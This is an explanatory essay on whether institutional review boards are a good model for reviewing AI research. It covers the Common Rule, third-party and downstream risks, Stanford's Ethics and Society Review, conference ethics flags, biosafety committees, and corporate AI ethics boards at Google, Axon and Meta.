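# AI ethics boards and research review: how far the comparison with institutional review boards holds

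## What does an institutional review board do, and what must it ignore?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. Most IRBs in the United States are at universities, and many other countries have similar bodies called research ethics committees. The idea has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI companies have set up ethics boards, Stanford University reviews certain research proposals for harm to society, and several proposals would require a review of the most capable models before release. IRBs protect people who agree to take part in a study, but many risks from AI fall on people who never agreed to them. How far the comparison holds therefore depends largely on what an IRB examines and what it leaves out.

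### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama to record the natural course of syphilis. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. This account comes from *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

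Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The Act required institutions that applied for federal health research money to have an IRB, and it directed a National Commission to work out the ethical principles behind such research. The Public Health Service had already required its grantees to have review committees since 1966, according to the National Academies. The Commission's best-known work, the Belmont Report of 1979, named three principles: respect for persons (people decide for themselves, and those less able to do so get extra protection), beneficence (protect people from harm, and where risk remains, maximise benefits and minimise harms) and justice (share the burdens and benefits of research fairly).

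The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote its regulations in 1981, and in 1991 HHS and other agencies adopted a shared version, which is why people call it the Common Rule. According to *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, the Belmont Report did not in itself change the fundamentals of the regulations. More of their detail comes from the Commission's separate report on IRBs, printed in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The Commission started from the premise that researchers should not be the only judges of their own studies, because their pursuit of knowledge may conflict with their concern for the welfare of the people they study.

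### One study through review

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to test whether a chatbot eases symptoms in people with depression. The team writes a protocol setting out the study's aims and procedures, and sends it to the IRB with the consent form. The team may not enrol anyone until the board approves the study. The steps below follow the Common Rule as it stood in June 2026 in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the regulation.

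How much scrutiny a study gets depends on its risk. Some work, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt. A single experienced member may approve, but not reject, certain listed kinds of study if they carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. A trial in depressed patients would probably go to a meeting of the full board.

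That board has at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one person concerned mainly with science, one concerned mainly with nonscientific matters, and one with no tie to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions but takes no other part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, who do not vote. A majority of the members, including a nonscientist, must attend, and approval needs a majority of those present.

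The board can approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every criterion on a list. The team must have minimised the risks to participants, where possible by using procedures the patients already undergo for diagnosis or treatment. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The team must also select participants fairly and not, for example, recruit people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. Where appropriate, the protocol must provide for safety monitoring, privacy, and further safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure. For the chatbot trial, a board might ask who reads the conversations and what happens if a participant writes about suicide in the middle of the night.

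The team must also seek informed consent, a person's free agreement to take part after learning the risks. According to the National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research*, the 1981 version of this requirement, which the 1991 Common Rule kept, has researchers tell each person the purpose and length of the study, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, the alternatives and how far records will stay confidential. They must also say whom to contact, whether compensation or treatment is available for injury if the study carries more than minimal risk, and that a person may refuse or leave at any time without penalty. A signature alone is not enough, and the Commission warned in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare notice against confusing the form of consent with its substance. Boards may waive or alter consent in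 limited circumstances, mainly in studies of minimal risk.

The board can approve the study, require changes or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The board has a veto, because under the eCFR text university officials cannot approve a study without the board's approval. They may still block a study that the board has approved.

The board's authority continues after the study starts. If a study needed review at a full board meeting, the board generally reviews it again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. The researchers may not change the procedures without approval, except to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. If they break the board's conditions, or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or end its approval, and it must report that decision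 to the institution and the federal agency.

### How well does review work?

Nobody has good evidence of how much protection these procedures provide. GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) aims to conduct three or four routine inspections a year, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has similar rules for research on the products it regulates, averaged 133 a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. At those rates, the two agencies would inspect about one board in seventeen each year. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, but neither agency had assessed whether review protects participants, in part because no validated measure exists and because IRBs are only one safeguard among several.

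HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to look for ways to measure IRBs' effectiveness, and its advisory committee discussed the matter in March 2023, according to PRIM&R (2023), a research ethics organisation. Two years later, *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) said that strong evidence of protection was still missing. This doesn't show that IRBs fail, but anyone who proposes an "IRB for AI" is borrowing a procedure whose results nobody has properly measured.

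Researchers' complaints are easier to document, and many are older than the Common Rule. Comments on the 1979 draft regulations, summarised in the final rule (HHS, 1981), included the charge that continuing review was "bureaucratic make-work". Some commenters argued that requiring prior review of research without HHS funding would intrude on academic freedom and even violate the First Amendment. HHS dropped that requirement and exempted most survey and interview research. The central conclusion of *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, a later report from the American Association of University Professors, is that boards too often apply the standards of clinical research to social science.

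*Environmental health and justice and the right to research* describes an IRB that questioned the "scientific value" of a study of chemicals in breast milk that mattered to Native communities. The article treats this as overstepping the board's mandate. Another complaint is delay, particularly when several institutions each review the same study, a problem the Commission had noticed by 1978. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single IRB for most research that involves several US institutions, which may send more work to independent boards.

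Independent boards are not affiliated with any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, and some are businesses that earn more by reviewing more studies. GAO found that their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, while mergers, some tied to private equity investment, reduced the number of boards. A board that depends on fees may be reluctant to turn work away. GAO tested this in 2009 by sending a protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards. One approved it, and later closed. Three boards are too few to represent the industry, but the result shows that a board can meet the formal requirements and still fail to notice that a product is invented.

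Defenders of the system can fairly reply that conflicts of interest are not limited to commercial boards. A survey cited in *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* covered 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions. In the previous year, 36 percent had at least one relationship with industry, and members had disclosed only two-thirds of these relationships to their boards. The usual remedy, as an interviewee in *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* describes it, is to ask members about conflicts before each review, train them to spot the less obvious ones and have them step aside. But nearly a third of the surveyed members who reported a conflict had taken part in the review anyway.

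HHS answered the charge of make-work by saying that a board cannot protect participants if it does not know how a study is going, and that a simple annual notice may be enough where the risk is low. The older argument for review also stands, because any conflict researchers have between pursuing knowledge and protecting participants' welfare would remain without the board.

### Who counts as a human subject?

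All of this applies only to research with human subjects. Under the Common Rule, a living individual is a human subject if a researcher obtains information or biological specimens about them by intervening or interacting with them. A living individual is also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates their identifiable private information or identifiable specimens. Private information covers what people do where they can reasonably expect not to be observed, and information they gave for a specific purpose and expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows or could readily find out whose it is.

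The chatbot trial has human subjects, but most AI research does not, because it studies an algorithm. A team that trains an image classifier and measures its error rate learns about the classifier, not about a living person. The same difficulty arises outside AI. At a workshop described in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), Daniel Nelson, a former head of human research protection at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the example of scientists who fit air monitors to diesel tractors and collect nothing about the farmers. If the study is about the tractor and the air around it, it has no human subjects. The person driving the tractor is a third party, exposed to any risk the research brings, but is not a participant, so the consent process does not cover them.

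Nelson also described interviews in which respondents provide information about their organisation rather than themselves. Workers who label images for an AI system may be in much the same position, since the researcher wants to know what is in the picture.

Research using data about people often escapes review as well. The Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information if the information is publicly available. It also exempts such research if the investigator records the data so that nobody can readily identify the people, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. A great deal of text and imagery collected from the web can fit either description. Vayena (2021), in *Towards a New Ethical and Regulatory Framework for Big Data Research*, argues that rules from the late 1970s leave gaps here, and that better techniques for learning about individuals from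 released data cast doubt on the safety of de-identified data. In partial recognition of the problem, the current regulation requires agencies to re-examine what counts as "identifiable" at least every four years.

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. An AI company that pays for its own experiments on users is usually not covered, even if those users are human subjects, unless it chooses to follow the rule. The FDA's separate regulations may apply if the product is a medical device.

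### The long-range-effects clause

Even when a study has human subjects, the board should consider only some of its possible consequences. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the criterion on risks and benefits, an IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. The regulation's example is the effect of research on public policy. So the board in the chatbot trial would weigh the danger that bad advice makes a participant worse, but not the possibility that a successful trial leads insurers to stop paying for human therapists.

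This makes the balance lopsided. A board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, and importance is hard to judge without considering how people will use the knowledge. Yet the board does not count harm from that use against the study.

The clause goes back to the Commission's 1978 report, where the example was policy "affecting a segment of the population". The Commission thought such effects relevant but left them to the institution, which might decline to host the research, and said that the IRB could advise on the decision. The National Academies comparison shows that the 1979 draft was broader and excluded "possible effects of applying knowledge gained", whether long-range or not. A few commenters found the exclusion unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few supported it. HHS put "long-range" back in the final rule, added the public policy example and said that it had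 clarified its intent.

Neither body gave an explicit reason for the exclusion. The most likely reason is that both wanted to limit boards to questions they could answer competently. Many commenters had objected that IRBs lacked the expertise to judge scientific merit, and when HHS issued the rule that kept the clause, it withdrew a proposed requirement that IRBs review research methods. The exclusion also suits a system organised around consent. The Commission expected that weighing risks would help a board decide whether participants had enough information to choose for themselves, and a participant can accept a risk to herself but not a change in public policy on behalf of everyone else.

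The Commission's suggestion that the IRB might advise the institution was dropped along the way. Officials can still refuse a study for its wider consequences, but the Common Rule does not require them to consider those consequences. Waeiss and colleagues write that only the United States prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. They nevertheless oppose giving the task to IRBs, which they regard as overburdened and poorly equipped to foresee such harms. They point instead to separate processes such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in which faculty help researchers plan for risks to society before the grant money is released.

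## Can research review protect people who never agreed to take part?

An IRB protects the people enrolled in a study, but in AI research the people most at risk are often not enrolled. In PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), the organisation's executive director, Elisa Hurley, argues that the most serious harm falls on the people the finished system is later used on. She gives the example of an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for more intensive care. Its designers treated past spending on health care as a sign of medical need. Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underrated their need. Asking everyone in the training data for consent would not have protected the patients the algorithm later passed over.

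The main objection to an "IRB for AI" is that it would not protect people who never agreed to take part. Part of the problem is the long-range-effects clause, a legal choice that the government could reverse. The other part is that some risks reach people whether or not they agree to take part, and no change to the regulations would alter that.

### The legal bar

If Waeiss and colleagues are right that only the United States forbids ethics committees to weigh downstream consequences, ethics review does not need such a ban. Even in the United States, the ban applies to IRBs but not to every reviewer. PRIM&R's *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research* cites federal oversight of "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm.

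A reader's comment under that post argues that IRBs already have some room to consider such harms. A board must weigh the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, and the commenter thinks that importance can be negative, for instance if people will foreseeably lose benefits or go to prison as a result. But a board that reasoned this way would be counting, as part of the knowledge's importance, effects that the regulation tells it to leave out when it weighs the study's risks. The commenter also saw a danger in giving boards this freedom, having heard at a PRIM&R meeting that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful.

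### Why refusing does not help

In an invented example, a hospital is testing a drug that damages the liver of one participant in 1,000. A woman who declines to join the trial avoids that risk, and the hospital can still enrol everyone who says yes. In the same city, people begin using an AI model that makes it easier to attack the water supply, and the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A resident who has never used the model bears the same added risk as a neighbour who uses it every day. If the developer asked all 500,000 residents for permission, it would have to either override those who said no or let a single refusal block the model for everyone.

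Waeiss and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on groups. A person who stays out of a study because its findings might harm her group is still exposed to that harm if other members join, a problem that information scientists call the "tyranny of the minority". At an OHRP workshop in September 2021, Daniel Nelson gave an example based on the case of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. Researchers collected genetic samples from some members of an isolated population of a few hundred, and later studies of those samples could stigmatise the whole population.

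### Third parties in medical trials

IRBs already approve medical trials that expose outsiders to some risks, and much of the OHRP workshop was about such trials. One speaker, the physician Donn Colby, described research on a cure for HIV. Daily drugs suppress the virus and stop people from passing it on, so the only way to test a possible cure is to take participants off the drugs and see whether the virus returns. If it does, a participant may infect a partner who never joined the trial.

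A Thai Red Cross research centre screens out applicants with risky sexual behaviour, tests participants often, and offers their partners counselling and, where appropriate, preventive medicine. These precautions reduce the risk to partners but do not remove it. Colby knew of two trial participants who had infected regular partners, even though the researchers had already counselled those partners.

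Reviewers can sometimes protect outsiders by advising against a study. In 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a working group whether to fund a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The group thought volunteers could reasonably accept the risk to themselves. But nobody knew how long volunteers could pass on the virus, and sexual partners, fetuses and other contacts might be exposed without knowing it. The group wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero. Since it could not establish that, and doubted that the trial was valuable enough to justify the risk, it advised NIH not to go ahead.

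Review can protect people who have not consented by limiting the risk to them. Speakers at the workshop disagreed about where the limit should be. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of medical ethics, argued that a "near zero" limit gives outsiders more protection than participants get when a board waives consent, since the Common Rule allows minimal risk in that case. She also described a looser standard from negligence law, under which people may impose reasonable risks on one another without asking. Seema Shah, another bioethicist, wanted particular caution about unusual risks, because people cannot take precautions against a danger they have no reason to expect.

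How far this applies to AI depends on how the harm occurs. A test of a driverless car on a public road is much like the Zika trial, because the experiment itself endangers passers-by. When a model helps an attacker, the harm comes instead from what someone else does with the product of the research. The workshop expressly excluded risks from the knowledge gained, which are the ones closest to the water-supply example.

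Protection also depends on whether anyone can tell in advance who might be hurt. The philosopher Jonathan Herington pointed out that researchers can protect a known third party by excluding the participant who would expose that person to risk. When nobody can identify the people at risk, the only sure protection may be to cancel the study, which can leave patients with the disease worse off. Herington did not think that a community could simply consent as a body, because its members will disagree about the risks and benefits, and a decision on their behalf lacks legitimacy unless someone has the political authority to make it. He would treat the matter as one of justice and ask which risks an individual may veto and how research distributes harms and benefits. That approach suits the water-supply example better than consent does, but it requires a committee to answer questions that elected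 governments struggle to settle.

### Should IRBs take on the job?

Carolyn Chapman and her co-authors argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in January 2025 that existing IRBs should systematically consider harm to groups from genomics and other data-heavy research, and that researchers should tell participants about it when seeking consent. The article drew 15 commentaries. Chapman replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025) that the main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, to do.

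In an editorial in the same issue, Waeiss and colleagues share the concern but reject the remedy. Besides the problem that refusing does not help, they argue that researchers often cannot say which group is at risk. A familiar social category may not closely match the people a study concerns, and analysis of a large dataset can create groups that nobody had recognised. Consulting communities also takes up their members' time. And the more a study relies on disclosure, the more it leaves participants to judge whether the research is acceptable, which Waeiss and colleagues regard as the researchers' job.

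These arguments are strong against relying on consent but weaker against having IRBs weigh group harm, because a board can require changes to a study without asking the group's permission. The editorial's case against giving IRBs that role rests mainly on practical complaints, such as poor training and weak operational support, some of which money could fix. Three of its four authors, Quinn Waeiss, Margaret Levi and David Magnus, helped create Stanford's ESR, which the editorial presents as an alternative. Another commentary, *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (2025), takes a position closer to Herington's and calls for structural solutions based on justice.

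At the OHRP workshop, the philosopher Daniel Hausman also suspected that IRBs would handle third-party risks badly, because they are overloaded and the task involves political questions about who should bear risk, but he could not name another institution that would do it. Nelson raised a more basic problem. More than half of his own examples did not count as human subjects research, so no IRB would have had authority over them. The same is true of most AI research. Deleting the long-range-effects clause would let boards consider those effects in the studies they review, but most AI studies would still never reach a board.

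### How Stanford reviews risks to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gets round this by attaching review to grant money, which AI researchers need whether or not they study people. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the ESR's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university.

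Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. In it, they describe the project's main risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, set out principles for reducing those risks, and explain how the research design applies them. The grant programme judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR.

At least two faculty members then read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a complementary background. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, though applicants never see the score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond. Those teams exchange replies with the panel's chairs, sometimes more than once, until the ESR is ready to make a recommendation. The programme releases no money until the review is complete, but it keeps the final decision.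 The ESR therefore has less power than an IRB, whose refusal university officials cannot overrule.

One team proposed sensors that would detect stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that employers or repressive governments might use the sensors for surveillance, but it offered no specific safeguards. When the panel asked for some, the researchers explained how they would protect their data and promised that every paper from the project would describe the design's privacy features and why they matter. The panel accepted this response. The papers may influence other engineers, but they offer little protection to a worker whose employer buys a version without those features.

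In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers behind all six large proposals and 10 of the seed proposals to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41. This could mean that its feedback improved the proposals or that its standards were low. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

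Twenty-six researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Fifteen of them (58 percent) said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four researchers could name a specific change, and two of those changes were substantial. One team working on buildings rethought its main research question and put privacy first. Six other researchers expected the process to shape projects that had barely begun. Another said the panel's points about data collection had come too late, because the team already had its data.

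These results show that many researchers found the process useful, but not how much it changed their attitudes or plans, because nobody had recorded those beforehand. A few participants had applied partly because the programme included ethics review, and they may have been more receptive than their colleagues. The evaluation also did not measure whether the process prevented any harm to society, and a one-year study could hardly have done so. The panel consisted entirely of faculty, so the third parties had no seat on it. Bernstein and colleagues did not include community stakeholders in designing the process, which they call an obvious limitation.

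The ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80 percent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. These figures reflect what researchers and panellists worry about, but they don't measure how often the harm occurs or whether the safeguards work.

One case from the same document shows how review can uncover a risk. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the ESR statement, they realised that someone could use it to develop poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. Neither the researchers nor the panel had a ready solution. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that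 the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR, which began work on its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Waeiss and colleagues concede that expanding this kind of review to hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of faculty time and might turn it into a checklist. They also describe a more binding version at the European Research Council, which makes researchers' promises part of the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues.

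### Ethics flags at AI conferences

AI conferences also review research for harm, but much later, usually after researchers have collected the data and run most of the experiments. By then, the conference can only refuse to publish the paper.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether that is enough to change the research. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes submissions and their reviews even when it rejects the paper. Reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had a flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these 1,857 papers, checked the likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. They then compared each new version with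 the old one on the point the reviewer had raised.

On that point, 217 papers showed no change. Another 153 showed mainly changes in wording, such as a longer discussion of harms. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, showed a change in the methods or procedures at issue, such as removing people's identifiers, seeking consent or adding a safety evaluation.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. But usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and some authors disputed it. The team invited 25 authors to interviews and three agreed, one of whom compared peer review to a "coin flip".

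The 17 percent only roughly measures the effect of a flag. It leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to get in, and projects that authors abandoned because of the flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons. The concessions that later disappeared are more informative, because they suggest that many authors were responding to the reviewers' power over the decision. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they submit to another conference. They also propose an ethics submission before the full paper, while the authors can still change the data collection and experiments.

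### The biosafety model

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) argues that people who want an IRB for AI may have picked the wrong committee to copy. She compares IRBs with animal research committees and institutional biosafety committees, and concludes that biosafety committees are the best model. These committees review work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined in the laboratory, and some also review research on dangerous pathogens and toxins. They grew out of a voluntary moratorium that scientists called on recombinant DNA research in the mid-1970s because they feared effects that nobody could foresee. Biosafety committees review hazardous experiments even when there are no human participants, so this model avoids the gap that Nelson found in the IRB's authority.

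Biologists sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups by the likelihood and severity of harm, and higher groups get closer scrutiny. NIH guidelines also sort experiments by the review they need. Some are exempt, some require only that researchers notify the institution's biosafety committee, and others need the committee's approval before they start. Experiments that give a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control also need approval from the NIH director. A committee has at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution.

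Jordan proposes four similar groups for AI. The lowest includes software that adapts a game to its player. The second includes diagnostic tools that might weaken doctors' skills, the third includes systems that form emotional bonds with people, and the fourth includes superintelligent systems that could escape human control. A local committee of at least seven members would generally handle the two lower groups, and a federal committee would also examine work in the two higher ones. Research with military or other dangerous uses would get a dual-use review, preferably at the federal level. Jordan would borrow from IRBs a short statement of principles like the Belmont Report and a public register of projects like those for clinical trials.

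The categories are the weak part of the plan. A biosafety committee can ask how infectious an organism is and whether a vaccine exists. Jordan's AI categories depend largely on how far a system interferes with people's decision-making, welfare and "self-concept", which is much harder to measure. The model in the water-supply example might not rank high on that scale, in which case the dual-use review would have to catch it.

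The federal tier is uncertain too. Jordan based it on an NIH committee that used to hold public hearings on the most worrying recombinant DNA projects. In April 2019, six months before her paper appeared, NIH gave that committee a broader role in discussing science, safety and ethics. A federal AI committee would need authority from Congress. Jordan warns that review boards might be unable to enforce their decisions without a powerful agency behind them.

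## How would a company's AI ethics board work, and why have some collapsed?

The weak enforcement that worries Jordan is an even bigger problem inside companies. Federal rules give an IRB its veto, whereas an AI company usually sets up an ethics board voluntarily and decides how much power to give it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes such a board as a collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. The researchers divide its design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They judge each option by whether it would reduce serious harm to large groups of people, so they consider the third parties whom an IRB leaves out.

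### What the board does and where it sits

An ethics board's least demanding responsibility is to advise the company's directors, who set its strategy and can replace its senior managers. The board might urge them to put more money into safety research or to turn down a military partnership. The directors don't have to follow this advice, so it works only if they already take the risks seriously.

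A board could also review models before release and research before publication. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could serve as an IRB for safety and ethics in general, not only for human subjects. It could assess a model's risks, check an assessment by the company's staff or commission one from outside. Neither limit of the Common Rule would apply, because the board could review a model that involved no human subjects and could weigh long-range effects. In the water-supply example, it could assess how much the model would help an attacker before the company released it. However, other teams may come to rely on the board and do less checking of their own, even though a part-time board may have time for only a quick look.

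A board could also review how the company manages risk in general and interpret ethical principles that are too vague to settle a particular case. It could hear from whistleblowers too. If a research lead threatens to fire an engineer who has found a safety flaw, a trusted ethics board could take the matter to the directors.

A board's influence depends on its legal structure. An internal board consists of employees, who know how the company works and whom to ask. But senior managers can disband the board, and members who oppose a profitable release risk their careers. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract. It is more independent, and the company can promise in the contract to follow its decisions.

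That promise makes the board's decisions legally binding on the company. Schuett and colleagues point out that the board still cannot force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. Rights attached to a special class of shares are usually easier to enforce, because they come from company law, but few companies are likely to give an outside body that much power.

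An external board could build more expertise by serving several companies, but if it depended on their fees, it would face the same commercial pressure as independent IRBs.

### Who sits on it

The first appointments can cause a board to fail, so Schuett and colleagues recommend that a formation committee with enough time and expertise make them. If the members then choose their own successors, the company cannot gradually steer the board by appointing friendlier people. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. A member should never be removed because the company disliked a decision.

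Larger boards can take more cases and include more points of view. Smaller ones find it easier to agree, but one member's conflict of interest can affect their decisions more. Full-time members would learn how the company works and could study a release properly, though the few people with the right expertise usually have other jobs. Companies often have little contact with the people their systems affect most, which is a reason to give marginalised communities a place on the board. Stanford's ESR did not give them one, as its panel was made up entirely of faculty.

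### How a voting rule can decide a case

Suppose an ethics board has ten members, and seven attend a meeting about a new model. Four vote to stop the release and three vote to allow it. If the rules require a majority of those present, the release stops. If they require a majority of all members, the motion needs six votes and fails, because the three absences have the same effect as votes against.

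IRBs use the first rule. Schuett and colleagues warn that a higher threshold can bias a board towards inaction, but the effect of inaction depends on the default. If the company may release a model unless the board objects, a failed vote lets the release go ahead. If the company needs the board's approval first, as a researcher needs an IRB's, a four-to-three vote in favour of release would fall short of the six votes required, and the company could not release the model.

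Other rules also affect whether a board can vote. If the quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a vote, had been eight, the seven could not have voted. A board that can meet only when the company asks may never get to vote on an urgent release.

### Money and information

A company that funds its ethics board directly has leverage over it. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays into several years in advance.

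Reliable information is hard for an ethics board to get. Employees on an internal board can ask their colleagues, but an external board depends on public sources and whatever the company shares. Managers may leave out bad news, delay it or hide it in long documents, while whistleblowers may exaggerate problems. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources, and they expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms. A board could hire its own auditor, but a company willing to be audited could commission the audit itself.

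This overlap leads to one of their main conclusions, that an ethics board does no job another part of the company could not do and is therefore only an extra "layer of defense". They think the duplication is worthwhile when the stakes are high, and that most of a board's value depends on members who are willing and able to pursue its purpose.

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists eight members, who would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

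One of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon announced that he had declined the invitation. On 1 April, according to Fortune (2019), a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for the removal of another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". More than 2,400 employees signed it, O'Brien and Lerman of the Associated Press reported in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. On 4 April Google closed the council, nine days after announcing it and before it met.

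One explanation is that Google chose the members badly. Schuett and colleagues say that two controversial appointments, James and the head of a drone company, contributed to the failure. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the ethics council had only one philosopher. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that Google had not explained how it chose the members.

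The other explanation is that the council had no power. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued in the same article that such a group needs authority to reject projects. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change research or products. The researcher Ben Wagner told O'Brien and Lerman that the council was part of a trend he calls "ethics-washing", a superficial show of ethics that helps a company avoid regulation. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called corporate ethics efforts a positive step overall but added that the chief executive still decides which suggestions to follow.

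Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had agreed to serve, disputes both criticisms. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she writes that the council was "not an ethics board" and that nobody meant it to control Google. By her account, the company wanted outspoken people who had knowledge it lacked and who could also listen and change their minds. At the first meeting, they were to spend a day looking for weaknesses in a proposed policy on face recognition. She thought Google had assembled exactly the group it wanted, and that the public would be less safe without it.

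James's own account, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), is mainly about the protest. She says she joined to offer a conservative view and test her thinking against people who might disagree. She rejects the employees' description of her and accuses Google of giving in to "a rage mob".

The dispute over members best explains why the council ended when it did. Google could drop it so easily because the council lacked power, and no contract or charter required Google to keep it. A veto would probably not have saved the council, because employees who objected to James as an adviser would have had more reason to object if she could help decide which products Google released. Bryson's defence is plausible for a council whose only job was to criticise. But the council never reviewed the policy, so nobody can check that defence or tell from this episode whether Google was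 ethics washing.

### Axon's drones

The AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board at Axon, the taser maker, lasted much longer. It had 11 members and held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each official meeting they attended, and travel expenses. An outside group, the Policing Project, provided staff, did research and drafted reports, and the board published two annual reports.

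Axon's AI ethics board had been running for three years when the company announced plans to develop taser-equipped drones for use in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon did not consult the board first. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly in June 2022, which effectively ended the board.

Axon's board is better evidence than Google's council that a board can collapse because it lacks power. It had members, money and a record of work, and the company bypassed it. The members who resigned drew attention to the drones but gave up any say over Axon's next product. Later in 2022, Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain, to give feedback on a limited number of products. That feedback is only advisory, and a company can announce a product without asking for it.

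### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. It rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company that has contracts with the board's members. This makes it hard for Meta to cut the board's budget as punishment for a ruling. The separation is incomplete because Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the members. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice. In 2023 the board had 22 part-time members and an annual budget of $20 million.

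The board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Meta has kept its promise to uphold the board's rulings. They also credit the board with changes to Meta's systems. Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, for example, so that they can rewrite it or appeal. The board also examined "cross-check", which gave some high-profile users special treatment. When Meta identified one of their posts as breaking the rules, the post could stay up for days while staff reviewed it again, even though that was when it was spreading fastest. The board made more than 32 recommendations, including that Meta remove such posts during the extra review.

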